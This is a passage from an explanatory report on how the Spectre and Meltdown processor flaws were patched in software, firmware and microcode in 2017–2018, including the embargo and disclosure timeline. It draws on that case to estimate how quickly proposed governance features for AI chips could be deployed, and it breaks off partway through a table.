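# Spectre and Meltdown as a precedent for emergency hardware-security changes

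## What can be changed in a processor after it is sold

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws in the way most modern processors run programs. Researchers made them public in January 2018. Google had reported the problem in confidence to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, according to Horn (2018) of Google's Project Zero security team. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), a paper by some of the people who discovered Spectre, states that the vulnerable designs were in billions of devices. Replacing that many processors quickly was impractical, so the industry had to alter the ones people already owned. Software and firmware fixes were ready about seven months after Google's report. The first chips with fixes built into their circuits went on sale about fifteen months after the report, and others took longer.

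The gap between those two speeds is relevant to a newer debate. Some policymakers and researchers want the chips that train and run AI systems to include functions that let an outside party check where a chip is or limit what it does. If a government decided it urgently needed such a function, the wait would depend heavily on which part of the chip had to change.

### The layers, from software to silicon

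A processor's circuits are fixed once it leaves the factory, but much of its behaviour depends on code, which is divided into layers that different companies control.

Applications are the top layer of a computer system, along with the compilers that translate a programmer's text into instructions for the processor. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is below them. It divides the machine's resources among programs and keeps the programs apart. Its core, the kernel, can reach nearly all the memory. The next layer is firmware, which is software stored on the device itself that starts and controls the hardware. On a PC or server, firmware usually comes from the OEM, the computer or motherboard maker that builds the chip vendor's parts into a product. Microcode, below the firmware, is code inside the processor that defines how some of its instructions behave. The silicon is the lowest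 layer, and a vendor can change it only by making new chips, either as a new stepping (a revised version of an existing design) or as a new design.

| Layer | Who must act | Can chips already sold receive it? | Rough time to first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or compiler | The developers of each program, who rebuild and reissue it | Yes | Days to months, program by program |
| Operating system | The operating system's developers | Yes | Weeks to months |
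| Firmware | The chip vendor, then each OEM | Yes, if the OEM still supports the machine | Months |
| Microcode | The chip vendor writes it; OEMs or operating systems deliver it | Yes, within what the circuits allow | Weeks to months |
| New stepping | The chip vendor and its factory | No | Several months to more than a year |
| New design | The chip vendor and its factory, then OEMs with new machines | No | Years |

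These times are order-of-magnitude estimates and cover only the period up to the first release. Reaching everyone takes longer at every layer, and far longer for the two silicon rows, because a silicon change spreads only as fast as people replace their machines.

Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, told a workshop in Washington in October 2018 that a few months pass between the private report of an ordinary flaw and the public patch, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*. Fixing a flaw in a processor's architecture takes longer because the vendor has to redesign and test the chip, computer makers have to build it into new machines and sell them, and owners then have to retire the old machines. Kocher thought it could take up to 30 years before factories stopped making vulnerable designs entirely, since embedded equipment keeps using old processor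 models long after laptops have stopped.

A stepping is the quicker of the two ways to change the silicon. Factories print circuits through a set of patterned masks, and for a stepping the vendor reworks some or all of the masks while keeping the basic design. Daniel Moghimi, a Google researcher, points out on SIGARCH's computer architecture blog that engineers who find a defect after tape-out, when the finished design has gone to the factory, can still fix it in the chip's next revision. Buyers cannot tell from a new product generation's name how much of the silicon is new, because a generation may contain a new design or a revision of the last one. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*, for example, groups Cascade Lake and Cooper Lake, two later generations of server chip, with the older Skylake design.

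### How a microcode update works

Microcode is the lowest layer that a vendor can still change after the sale. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works in x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make for PCs and servers. For complex instructions, the processor looks up a sequence of simpler steps, called microcode, in a read-only memory on the chip. In 1994, a division error in Intel's Pentium, the "fdiv bug", showed how expensive it was to be unable to correct processors already in use. Intel's processors have accepted microcode updates since 1995, and AMD's since 1999.

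To apply an update, the processor copies the new steps into a small separate memory, together with a set of triggers, and leaves the read-only memory unchanged. Each trigger marks a place in the original microcode where the processor jumps to the new steps instead. The AMD chips that Koppe and colleagues studied, from two designs sold between 2003 and 2013, had room for eight triggers.

That small memory loses its contents when the processor resets, so the machine has to load the update again at every start. Intel prefers that the OEM's firmware carry the update. The processor looks for a suitable update in the flash memory that holds the firmware, and loads it before running the firmware's first instruction. Later in the start-up, the operating system checks whether it has a newer revision and, if so, loads it. Yu and Petkov, in *The Linux Microcode Loader*, explain that this second route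 is useful because it reaches machines the OEM has stopped supporting. Intel issues a separate update for each combination of stepping and package, so a fix for a range of products requires many files, and somebody has to test each one.

Before it accepts an update, a modern processor checks the vendor's cryptographic signature, which only the holder of the vendor's secret key can produce. Intel has signed its updates since 1995, while AMD introduced strong protection only in 2011. Older AMD chips checked no signature, and Koppe and colleagues wrote their own microcode for them, including hidden backdoors. Vendors also encrypt updates. Ernie Brickell, who once led a security architecture review team at Intel, explained in the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Beyond Spectre* (2019) that one reason is to make it harder for attackers to work out the flaw by studying the fix while many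 users have yet to install it.

An update can do only what the processor's existing circuits support. In the AMD chips, hardware alone decoded common, speed-critical instructions such as basic arithmetic, so these never passed through the memory where a trigger could catch them. An update that adds checks can also slow the processor down. Where the circuits allow it, an update can add a feature as well as repair a flaw. Intel describes one that gave processors already in use a new control register, a kind of switch for software to set, although software had to change to use it. Moghimi thinks Intel has "gotten lucky several times" in being able to mitigate flaws through microcode, and that the rest of the industry should design more patchable parts for problems nobody has foreseen.

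Some hardware in a processor cannot be changed by an update. Brickell's example at the workshop was the hardware that validates the patches. If an update could rewrite that hardware, something else would have to check the update, and that other part would then be unpatchable. The chain of checks has to end somewhere, and engineers call the part where it ends the root of trust. It checks the signatures of everything loaded after it, and vendors usually fix it at manufacture, so a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip does.

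Brickell also raised a weakness in the encryption: many processors share one global key for decrypting their updates, and if a capable adversary extracted it, there would probably be no evidence of the extraction. The machine's owner also has to agree to the update. Brickell said some administrators of critical systems never patch because they worry more about an outage than about an attack.

### Speculative execution and the three flaws

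In speculative execution, a processor runs instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and discards the results if they are not. Processors do this because memory is slow. A value that decides what a program does next may take several hundred ticks of the processor's clock to arrive, and the processor would waste that time if it waited. Instead, it saves its current state, predicts which way the program will go, and carries on. These predictions are often more than 99% accurate, according to *Meltdown and Spectre in three minutes*, an explanation by the Linux company Red Hat.

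Red Hat compares speculative execution to a coffee shop. A regular customer orders the same drink every morning, so the barista starts making it as soon as the customer walks in, and writes the customer's name on the cup. One day the customer asks for something different. The barista throws the first cup away and makes the new drink, but anyone watching the counter could have read the name on the first cup.

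When a processor guesses wrong, it restores its official state, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can detect those traces by timing memory accesses. Chip designers had assumed that nobody could observe the discarded work. All three flaws disclosed in January 2018 leak data in this way, and they let an attacker read secrets but not alter them. The flaws differ in whose secrets they leak and in what went wrong to expose them.

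Variant 1, one of the two Spectre variants, affects programs that run untrusted code inside themselves. Web browsers do this with scripts from websites, and rely on checks to keep each script within its own area of memory. The processor may speculate past a check before its result is known, and the script can then learn what is elsewhere in the browser's memory. Switching speculation off would slow processors far too much, and the places where it does harm are scattered through ordinary programs, so the remedy was to analyse vulnerable software and recompile it, as Google (2018) explained. Red Hat and others added barriers at the risky points in the Linux kernel, with new tools to help find them.

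Variant 2, the other half of Spectre, lets one program attack another. Programs that run on the same processor core share the tables the core uses to make its guesses, so a hostile program can influence the guesses made while a different program is running. It may then learn the secrets of that program, of the kernel or, on a cloud server, of another customer. Google judged this variant hard to use but potentially powerful. Software had little control over the shared tables, and Kocher and colleagues could find no officially defined way to clear them. A microcode update could add the missing controls, which operating systems then had to use. Google also devised a software alternative, the "retpoline", which replaces the vulnerable kind of jump with a sequence of instructions that keeps a wrong guess harmless. Users could adopt it without waiting for microcode, but the software had to be recompiled.

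Meltdown, also called Variant 3, lets an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. Because the kernel can normally reach most of the machine's memory, the program can also read passwords and other people's files. The tests in *Meltdown* (2018) read up to 503 kilobytes a second on an Intel chip, but the same attack did not succeed on the AMD and Arm processors tested. The affected chips fetched data without waiting to check whether the program had permission to read it. An operating system can work around this fault in the circuits. Until 2018, operating systems usually kept the kernel's memory on every program's map of addresses, marked as off limits. The patch removes nearly all of it from the map while the program runs, leaving the processor almost no kernel memory to fetch by mistake. Experiments in *Meltdown* confirmed that an early version of the patch, KAISER, stopped the attack, although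 a few small areas of kernel memory had to stay on the map.

Each of these remedies is a mitigation, a change that blocks or weakens an attack without necessarily removing the flaw behind it. Kocher and colleagues called software and microcode countermeasures "stop-gap measures" and argued that a sound solution would need new processor designs. Still, a stop-gap that reaches the chips already in use can protect far more people in its first year than a perfect chip that has just gone on sale.

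### Chip governance features

A chip governance feature is a function in or beside an AI chip that lets an outside party check or limit where or how the owner uses the chip. Proposals go back several years and vary a lot in how deeply they are built into the hardware, and three of them cover most of that range.

The first is location verification. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers get around the restrictions. A chip that could prove its location would help both inspectors and honest owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use the evidence to show that their chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer. One method is to time how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within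 one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, says that the method is precise to about 50 miles and can be installed with a software update. Timing alone does not establish which chip answered, so the chip also has to supply an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running.

Software of this kind is already in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that "neocloud" companies outside the United States (newer firms that rent out AI computing) would have to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the tool as verifying the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to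 Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and communication delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips.

Expiring licences go further, because they can stop a chip from working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on each chip that requires a regularly renewed licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. If a smuggler had acquired the chip, or its user refused a legally required check, the key would lapse and the module would block the chip. The module could also refuse to run out-of-date firmware, which would force owners to install patches that owners of ordinary processors can decline. CNAS thought firmware updates could add an early version to chips bound for export. A version able to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip would need tougher hardware, which CNAS expected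 to take 18 months to four years to develop.

On-chip metering would keep a trustworthy count of a chip's computation, so that an outsider could tell whether its owner had trained an AI model above an agreed size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility, treats metering as the foundation for any rule based on a threshold of computation, but places it among those still in research and development. It rates location checks by signal delay as near-term and finds that hardware-enforced licensing still needs research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that could limit total training computation by putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that verifies how the owner uses the chip. This design doesn't fit neatly into the layers above, because it adds hardware next to the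 chip without changing the chip's own circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could fit such devices to existing chips once someone has built the components.

If an urgent feature needs only software or firmware, it can reach chips already in data centres, and the months that the Spectre and Meltdown patches took are a fair first guess at the wait. If it needs new circuits, it will arrive only in new chips, and those already in use will go on running without it. Which of these a feature needs depends largely on how hard the chip's owner will try to defeat it. A location check could be a software tool if the owner is a cooperative cloud company, or a hardened circuit if the owner is a smuggler with a laboratory. Resistance from owners was hardly a problem in 2018, when most of them wanted the fix.

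## June 2017 to January 2018: fixes built under embargo

Google's report of 1 June 2017 described only the two Spectre variants. According to Horn, the Project Zero team had discussed whether an ordinary program could read the kernel's memory directly, and had thought it unlikely. The team later tried it, found that it worked, and reported what became Variant 3, or Meltdown. It did so before 28 July, when another researcher, Anders Fogh, published his own failed attempt. The companies therefore had up to eight weeks less to prepare for Meltdown than for Spectre. But the fix for Meltdown was the furthest along, because the fix's designers had published a prototype before Google's first report.

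Project Zero ordinarily gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. That deadline would have fallen on 30 August. The team granted extra time on 7 August, as SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures* reports, and after consulting the companies it chose 9 January 2018 as the new publication date. Until then the flaws were under an embargo, an agreement to keep them secret while vendors prepared fixes.

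Researchers outside Google also found the flaws. Kocher and colleagues reported Spectre to Intel, AMD, Arm, Qualcomm and others, and learned only afterwards that their work partly overlapped with Project Zero's. Academics and Cyberus, a German security company, found Meltdown independently. At the National Academies workshop, Kocher described the embargo as more chaotic than usual. Companies, researchers and journalists had competing interests, some companies knew what was going on and others did not, and each company took its own approach to notifying customers.

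### Who knew, and when

Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other firms, which make the chips. In *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, Kim (2018) told a US Senate committee on Arm's behalf that the company informed its two kinds of customer at very different times. "Architecture partners" design their own processors to Arm's specifications. Arm could not know whether those designs were vulnerable, so it told these partners within 10 days. "Implementation partners" manufacture processors that Arm has designed in full. Arm told them only in January 2018, on the grounds that they would use Arm's fixes rather than write their own. That reasoning accounts for the time needed to write a fix, but not the time a manufacturer needs to test it and pass it on to the makers of phones and other devices.

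Intel (2018) explained its approach in a 31 January letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It said a "core group of industry participants" had developed the fixes first, but did not say how many or which companies were in the group. Once the fixes were far enough along, Intel gave certain customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, the information they needed to install them, on condition that they kept it confidential until 9 January.

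The letter gave no date for that second step, but a confidential Intel memo seen by SearchSecurity dates the first disclosure of Variant 2 to OEMs to 29 November, 181 days after Google's report. The OEMs, which had to pass the new firmware on to users, therefore had about six weeks of the planned seven months to prepare.

Intel told no government before the news broke. The obvious US bodies to tell were US-CERT, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and CERT/CC, a federally funded team at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of security flaws for about 30 years. Both learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel told the committee that it had informed only companies that could help protect users, and had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also answered the committee's questions, and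 none of them had told either body, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

| Who | When they learned | Days before the news broke |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 216 |
| Arm's architecture partners | By 11 June 2017 | At least 206 |
| OEMs, from Intel, about Variant 2 | 29 November 2017 | 35 |
| Arm's implementation partners | January 2018 | 2 at most |
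| US-CERT and CERT/CC | 3 January 2018 | 0 |

The companies brought the announcement forward six days, to 3 January, after work on one of the fixes exposed the problem. SecurityWeek reports that outside experts had noticed operating-system developers preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. By the evening of 2 January, people on the forum MetaFilter were discussing a press report of a "fundamental design flaw" in Intel's chips, in the thread *Intel CPU design flaw forces Linux and Windows kernel redesign* (2018).

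### Kernel page-table isolation

The patches that attracted attention were the fix for Meltdown. Linux developers had been working on them in public for two months, first as KAISER and then as kernel page-table isolation (KPTI).

Operating systems had kept the kernel in each program's page table, the program's map of addresses, because switching between tables slowed the processor down. The processor keeps recently used entries from the table in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Switching to a different table emptied the TLB, and refilling it took time.

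Developers had tried separate maps before. *KAISER*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes a version Ingo Molnar wrote in 2003 to relieve a shortage of addresses on 32-bit machines. Some Linux distributors shipped it, but it slowed computers too much to get into the main version of the kernel.

The idea returned in 2016 as a security measure. Operating systems place the kernel at a random position in memory each time they start, so that an attacker who has found a bug in it doesn't know which address to target. Researchers had discovered several ways to work out that position by timing. In one, a program tries to access the same forbidden address twice, and the second refusal comes slightly sooner if the address holds kernel memory. If the kernel were not on the program's map, these timings would not reveal its position. One of the groups that suggested this suspected it would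 be too slow to be practical.

Gruss, Lipp and colleagues at Graz University of Technology built a working version of KAISER, which *KASLR is Dead* describes. KAISER gives each program two memory maps. The full map includes the kernel, and the processor uses it only while the kernel is running. The second, or "shadow", map includes the program's own memory and a very small part of the kernel. When the program asks the kernel for a service, or a device interrupts, entry code in that small part of the kernel switches the processor to the full map. The kernel switches back when it has finished. The researchers placed the top levels of the two maps next to each other in memory, so the entry code could switch by changing a single bit in the register that points to the map. They measured a slowdown of 0.28%.

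Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64*, offered the code to Linux developers on 4 May 2017, four weeks before Google's report. Horn commented on it the next day, in a thread archived as *Re* (2017). The main defence against Meltdown was thus public before anyone had reported Meltdown to a chip company. The protection was inadvertent, as several of the same researchers say in *Meltdown*.

Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018), in *Kernel Isolation*, explain that the Graz team had developed the prototype mainly on virtual machines and one ordinary Intel computer to show that the approach was sound, and had not tried to make it reliable enough for everyday use. Dave Hansen, a Linux developer at Intel, took it over. He posted a reworked version on 31 October and presented it as a way to protect the kernel's random position (Hansen (2017), in *[PATCH 00/23] KAISER*). Ten days later he wrote that the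 work would not have been possible without the Graz code as a starting point (Hansen (2017), in *[PATCH 08/30] x86, kaiser*).

The biggest addition was support for a feature of some processors that tags each TLB entry with the map it belongs to. The tags let the processor switch maps without emptying the TLB, which removes much of the slowdown that had caused the 2003 version to fail. The timing was again lucky, because Linux had only just gained support for the tags, in version 4.14.

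Much of the remaining effort went into rare cases. Some hardware interrupts can arrive at any moment, including the brief interval after the kernel has switched to the program's map but before it has returned control to the program. The code that switches maps then can't use its usual method to tell which map to restore. KAISER had also left each process's kernel "stack", the kernel's working memory for that process, visible on the shadow map, where Meltdown might have read it. The Linux developers replaced these stacks on the shadow map with small entry stacks that hold much less data and are used only briefly. The developers mostly worked by finding a test that crashed the kernel, fixing the cause and moving on to the next test. Almost all of the tests already existed.

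*The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017), an LWN article, reported that by 20 December the patch set had reached version 163 and contained 51 patches. Developers would normally have debated such a basic change for years, particularly one that slowed the kernel by about 5%. Corbet wrote that the patch set had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline", and expected it to go into Linux 4.16. By 30 December Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, had merged it into 4.15, very late in that version's development (Corbet, 2017, *Kernel page-table isolation merged*).

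Microsoft and Apple could use the same idea but had to write their own code, because their kernels are built differently. Microsoft designed its version, KVA Shadow, only to stop attacks like Meltdown, and not hiding the kernel's position kept the design simpler. Apple also had to protect phones and tablets with Arm-based processors. Those processors have separate registers for the program's memory map and the kernel's. Apple used a related control to shrink the range of kernel addresses visible while a program runs, so it did not need a second copy of the map.

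How much KPTI slows a program depends on how often the program calls the kernel. In an extreme test on a machine without the tags, with more than 10 million calls a second on each processor, Gruss and colleagues measured a slowdown of over 800%. The busiest services they found at Netflix, its databases, made about 50,000 calls a second. At that rate the slowdown was 2.6% without the tags and 1.1% with them. Linux users could turn KPTI off when starting the machine.

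KPTI was merged into Linux about seven months after Google's report, but the fix took longer than that to create. Researchers had proposed the principle the year before, and a prototype, the tags and the tests were all available or nearly so when the engineers started. Between June and December, the engineers turned a published idea into a product, which is considerably easier than inventing a fix.

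### Retpoline

Variant 2 needed a different fix because KPTI does not stop Spectre. The attack exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination a program works out as it runs. On the Intel Haswell server chip that Horn studied, one of the prediction mechanisms identified a jump by only the lower 31 bits of its address. A hostile program could therefore mislead that mechanism with its own jumps at addresses that shared those bits. Horn's demonstration ran inside a virtual machine and read the host computer's kernel memory at about 1,500 bytes a second, after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

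Google first considered disabling the processor features involved. According to a Google statement quoted by ITPro Today, the company was sure this would work, but many applications slowed down considerably, and an application's speed could depend on what others on the same core were doing. Paul Turner, a Google engineer, found a way to leave speculation on but redirect it so that it did no harm.

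The method relies on the fact that many processors predict one sort of jump separately. When a program calls a function, it has to know where to return afterwards. The processor writes the return address in the program's memory and also puts a copy in a small internal list, which it uses only for predictions. Turner, in *Retpoline*, replaces each indirect branch with a sequence that makes the two copies disagree:

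1. The program calls a short piece of code inside the sequence. The processor records the return address in both places, and that address leads to an endless loop.
2. The code overwrites the copy in memory with the destination the program really wants. The copy in the internal list still leads to the loop.
3. The code executes a return. The processor predicts the destination from its internal list, and speculatively runs around the loop, where there is nothing to leak.
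4. The processor reads the true destination from memory, abandons the loop and continues from the right place.

An attacker cannot influence the guess at any point. The name "retpoline" combines "return" and "trampoline", because speculation bounces around the loop until the processor knows the real destination. Programs run more slowly because the processor can no longer make a useful guess at the destination. Programmers can recover some of the speed by having the program check for the most likely destination first and, if it matches, jump there directly.

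Retpoline could be ready in months because it required no hardware changes. Intel, AMD and Arm processors already had some form of the internal list of return addresses, and software could control it with ordinary call and return instructions, so the change could go into compilers. When the flaws became public, a version for the GCC compiler was available and one for LLVM, another widely used compiler, was under review. Google licensed the technique to everyone for free.

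Turner also thought that most software could wait. An attacker needs detailed knowledge of the victim program to find suitable instructions in its memory, and a way to observe the traces those instructions leave. Operating-system kernels are the best targets because millions of machines run nearly identical copies. Recompiling the kernel and the software that runs virtual machines would therefore remove much of the danger long before every application was rebuilt.

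Retpoline had limits when Google published it. The processor's internal list of return addresses holds a fixed number of entries, and if it runs out, the processor may fall back on a predictor that an attacker can train. Software sometimes has to refill the list with harmless entries, for example when control returns from a virtual machine to its host. Intel's *Retpoline* explains that some processor models also need updated microcode to make the hardware behave predictably. Owners of those models could not entirely avoid waiting for firmware updates.

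The early announcement also disrupted Google's plan to present the retpoline method in a more orderly way. Turner (2018), in *[RFC] Retpoline*, posted it to Linux developers in the early hours of 4 January and apologised for the "discombobulation".

### New controls over branch prediction

Intel responded to Variant 2 by letting the operating system manage the predictor. Its microcode updates added three controls, which Intel (2018) described in a specification as new interfaces between the processor and system software.

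Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS) is a setting that stops less privileged software, such as an ordinary program, from controlling the guesses the processor makes for more privileged software, such as the kernel. It doesn't protect two programs at the same privilege level from each other. A separate command, the Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier (IBPB), does that by stopping software that ran before the command from controlling guesses made after it. Intel's *Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier* recommends issuing the command when the processor switches from one user's application or virtual machine to another.

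The third control, Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors (STIBP), deals with programs that run at the same time on one core. Many Intel cores can run two streams of instructions at once, using shared prediction hardware. STIBP stops one stream from controlling the other's branch predictions. IBRS has the same effect while it is on, according to Intel's *Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors*, so an operating system does not need both at once. STIBP can also affect prediction for the other stream, which is why Intel says software should turn it off before one side of the core goes to sleep.

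Intel could have these controls ready in months because it already had a working system for delivering microcode updates. It still had to write and test the new microcode. The approach also depended on the existing circuits having some way to restrain the predictor, and nobody outside Intel could have known in advance whether they did.

Unlike KPTI, the controls did nothing until an operating system turned them on, and each use slowed the machine somewhat. In January 2018, Linux developers were still working out when to use each one. They debated whether the kernel should leave IBRS on when it returned to an ordinary program, which gives stronger protection, or switch to STIBP, which should be faster. One developer could no longer find the Intel white paper they had read a couple of days earlier, and Andrew replied with the link in *Re*.

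Of the three fixes, the microcode had the least time for outside testing. The confidential memo shows that Intel gave third parties the first updates for Variant 2 on 24 December, 10 days before the news broke and 16 days before the planned disclosure date. Linux developers had been able to read and test the page-table patches since October. Intel later withdrew some of this microcode because it made computers restart unexpectedly.

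### Whether secrecy bought speed

Intel told the House committee that informing more companies during the embargo was unlikely to have sped up the development or installation of fixes, and would have made a leak more likely. It also thought that operators of power stations, hospitals and similar facilities had lost little by not being told, because most industrial control computers run only their own built-in software and an attacker would have trouble getting hostile code onto them. Intel said it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

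CERT/CC agreed that early disclosure should be limited, but thought more organisations should have been told. Art Manion, who managed its technical analysis of vulnerabilities, testified to the Senate in July 2018 that the process had been "reasonably successful" (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). Competitors had cooperated, and large software and cloud companies had protected many users at once. But he said the companies involved had arguably gone too far in trying to prevent a leak. CERT/CC usually tells more vendors and other interested parties, and Manion could recall only a few leaks by organisations it had told, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases.

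Separating the invention of a fix from its delivery makes the two sides' claims easier to judge. Intel has a good case on invention, because only Intel could write its microcode and few people knew how its predictors worked. A hospital or PC maker told about Variant 2 in July could have contributed little to the design of IBRS.

KPTI is an awkward example for Intel, however, because developers improved it in the open. Core Linux developers rewrote much of Hansen's code, and many others made suggestions. Corbet remarked that any remaining bugs would not be due to a lack of experienced reviewers. Openness probably made the fix better and faster, but it also revealed the secret. In *Notes from the Intelpocalypse*, Corbet (2018) writes that rumours of a hidden processor flaw had been circulating since before LWN's first article on the patches in November.

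The secrecy did the most harm to the delivery of updates. Intel explained in its letter that it sells components and needs its customers' help to get an update to users. Yet it gave OEMs only 35 days' notice before the news broke, and the first microcode reached third parties over Christmas. Intel assured the committee that significant mitigations were "already available and in place" when the story leaked. That was true of the patches in the main Linux kernel, but on 2 January the Windows update had not yet been released, and many PCs would need firmware that their OEMs had barely had time to test. At the workshop, Kocher attributed bugs in the first microcode fixes to the limited time for testing.

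Manion listed seven sets of side effects from the early updates and attributed them to the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, a lack of lead time. Not all of them support the case for telling more people in advance. One Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting, and the first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the machine. Microsoft had known about the flaws long enough to build its own version of KAISER, so being left out cannot explain those mistakes. The antivirus failures support the case better. Some antivirus software stopped working because it relied on the kernel and programs sharing one memory map, and its makers might have caught the problem sooner with a few weeks' notice.

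Even where nothing broke, organisations that had not known about the flaws before 3 January spent a great deal of effort trying to understand them, and Manion thought this drew attention away from more urgent security problems. The danger to many of these organisations was modest. Manion's advice, which somebody at US-CERT could have prepared in December, was that individual users might gain little from the updates and that operators of safety-critical systems should not install them without significant testing.

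Because of the embargo, some defences were ready when the public heard about the attacks. It is hard to say how much harm this prevented. Arm found no way to use Spectre on its processors to extract data from a mobile device, but Kim also told the Senate that Arm could not detect whether anyone had exploited the flaws. Several groups had found them independently within months, so a well-funded intelligence agency might have found them too.

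Governments are customers and regulators, and some run hacking operations, so a company that warns one government about a flaw before publication has to decide whether to warn the others. Microsoft has a programme that gives approved governments notice of flaws five days before publication. That would have been too late for Spectre and Meltdown, because the news came out six days before the planned date.

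Manion concluded that the more parties a case involves, the shorter its embargo should be, and that a case this large was unlikely to stay secret for long. A short embargo is difficult for hardware flaws because they affect many companies and take many months to fix. Telling people in stages partly addresses this problem. Under the scheme Manion described, chip makers learn of a flaw first, then operating-system developers and others who build on the chips, and then, in rare cases, large cloud companies and those who protect critical infrastructure.

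Arm moved in that direction within months. When researchers found a related flaw, Variant 4, later in 2018, Arm notified the affected implementation partners roughly a month before publication. It also sent its chief architect from Cambridge to Washington to brief the Department of Homeland Security in advance.

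## January to April 2018: the firmware updates go out, fail and are reissued

On 4 January 2018, the day after the flaws became public, Intel (2018) announced that it had already issued updates for most of its processor products introduced in the past five years. It said the updates would make computers "immune from both exploits", and it expected to cover more than 90% of those products by the end of the following week. On 11 January, Intel's chief executive committed the company to covering 90% by 15 January and the rest by the end of the month (Krzanich, 2018, *Security First Pledge*). Updates for older products would follow, in the order customers wanted.

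These percentages were shares of processor products, not of computers. Intel counted an update as issued once it had given the microcode to the OEMs and software companies that would pass it on, so a computer's owner could still be waiting for the firmware long afterward.

### The reboot fault

On the day of the pledge, Intel confirmed that the new firmware was causing unexpected restarts on some computers with Haswell and Broadwell processors, which date from 2013 and 2014. On 17 January Intel announced that it had reached the 90% mark, and that it had reproduced the fault on machines with Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge, Skylake and Kaby Lake processors. Among processors from the previous five years, only the newest, Coffee Lake, seemed unaffected, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spectre CPU patches can cause unwanted reboots, Intel warns* (2018). By 8 February, however, Intel's list of microcode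 to stop using also included the first Coffee Lake updates.

Healthcare Innovation's *Meltdown-Spectre* reports that Intel at first told OEMs not to withdraw the updates and advised data-centre administrators to weigh the restarts against their own security needs. Intel reversed that advice on 22 January. According to the statement that DV Hardware reproduced, it had found the cause of the restarts on Haswell and Broadwell, and it now recommended that OEMs, cloud providers, software companies and end users stop deploying the current versions. These included much of the 90% coverage that Intel had announced on 17 January. Reuters' *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018) quotes an apology from Navin Shenoy, the head of Intel's data-centre business.

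The advice to stop installing the update didn't help customers who already had it. Dell, HP and Lenovo planned to return their customers to earlier firmware, according to CRN's *Microsoft Deploys Windows Update To Help Undo Intel's Troubled Spectre Patch*. Microsoft had a quicker method, because the operating system turns on the new microcode controls and Windows could stop using them. A few days after Intel's announcement, Microsoft released an update that switched off the Variant 2 fix and left the other fixes running. This stopped the restarts in Microsoft's tests, according to its *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2*.

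Microsoft's decision to disable a security fix was reasonable. In its experience, unstable machines could lose or corrupt data, and as of 25 January it knew of no attack on customers that used Variant 2. Microsoft recommended that customers turn the fix back on once Intel had resolved the fault on their device. An owner who installed the corrected microcode but forgot this step could have remained unprotected against Variant 2, even with all the necessary code on the machine.

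The dates support Kocher's view that the first microcode had too little testing. Third parties had it for only 11 days before Intel's announcement of 4 January. Intel began sending partners an early version of the corrected microcode for Haswell and Broadwell on 20 January and cleared it for general use at the end of February, after more than five weeks of outside testing.

### The second attempt

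Intel published its progress in a table that it reissued every few weeks. The edition of 6 March 2018, Intel's *microcode revision guidance* (2018), sorts the updates into four stages:

- **Planning:** Intel has not yet set a schedule.
- **Pre-beta:** Intel is doing early testing itself.
- **Beta:** Intel has given the update to customers, under a confidentiality agreement, for them to test.
- **Production:** Intel has finished all its testing and authorises customers to use the update on working systems.

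Intel had already signed the updates it released in beta. Unless someone found a fault, the production file was identical to the beta file, so customers at that stage were waiting only for test results.

The first corrected updates, for several kinds of Skylake chip, came out on 7 February. For some of those chips, Intel reissued the original update unchanged. It had told customers to stop using that update, but further testing showed that it did not have the fault. Owners who had removed it had gone without protection unnecessarily for about two weeks, although Intel could hardly have known that when it called a general halt.

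In *Latest Intel Security news*, Shenoy (2018) announced on 20 February that production microcode was available for Kaby Lake, Coffee Lake and more of the Skylake range, including Intel's latest server processors. Microcode for Haswell and Broadwell was out by 28 February, according to SecurityWeek, and for Ivy Bridge and Sandy Bridge by 6 March. On 15 March Intel said, in a statement carried by TechPowerUp (2018), that it had released microcode for all the products from the past five years that needed it.

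Successive editions of the guidance show the work moving from newer chips to older ones. The table tracks four chip families and gives the year each went on sale.

| Chip family | 8 February | 20 February | 6 March | 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
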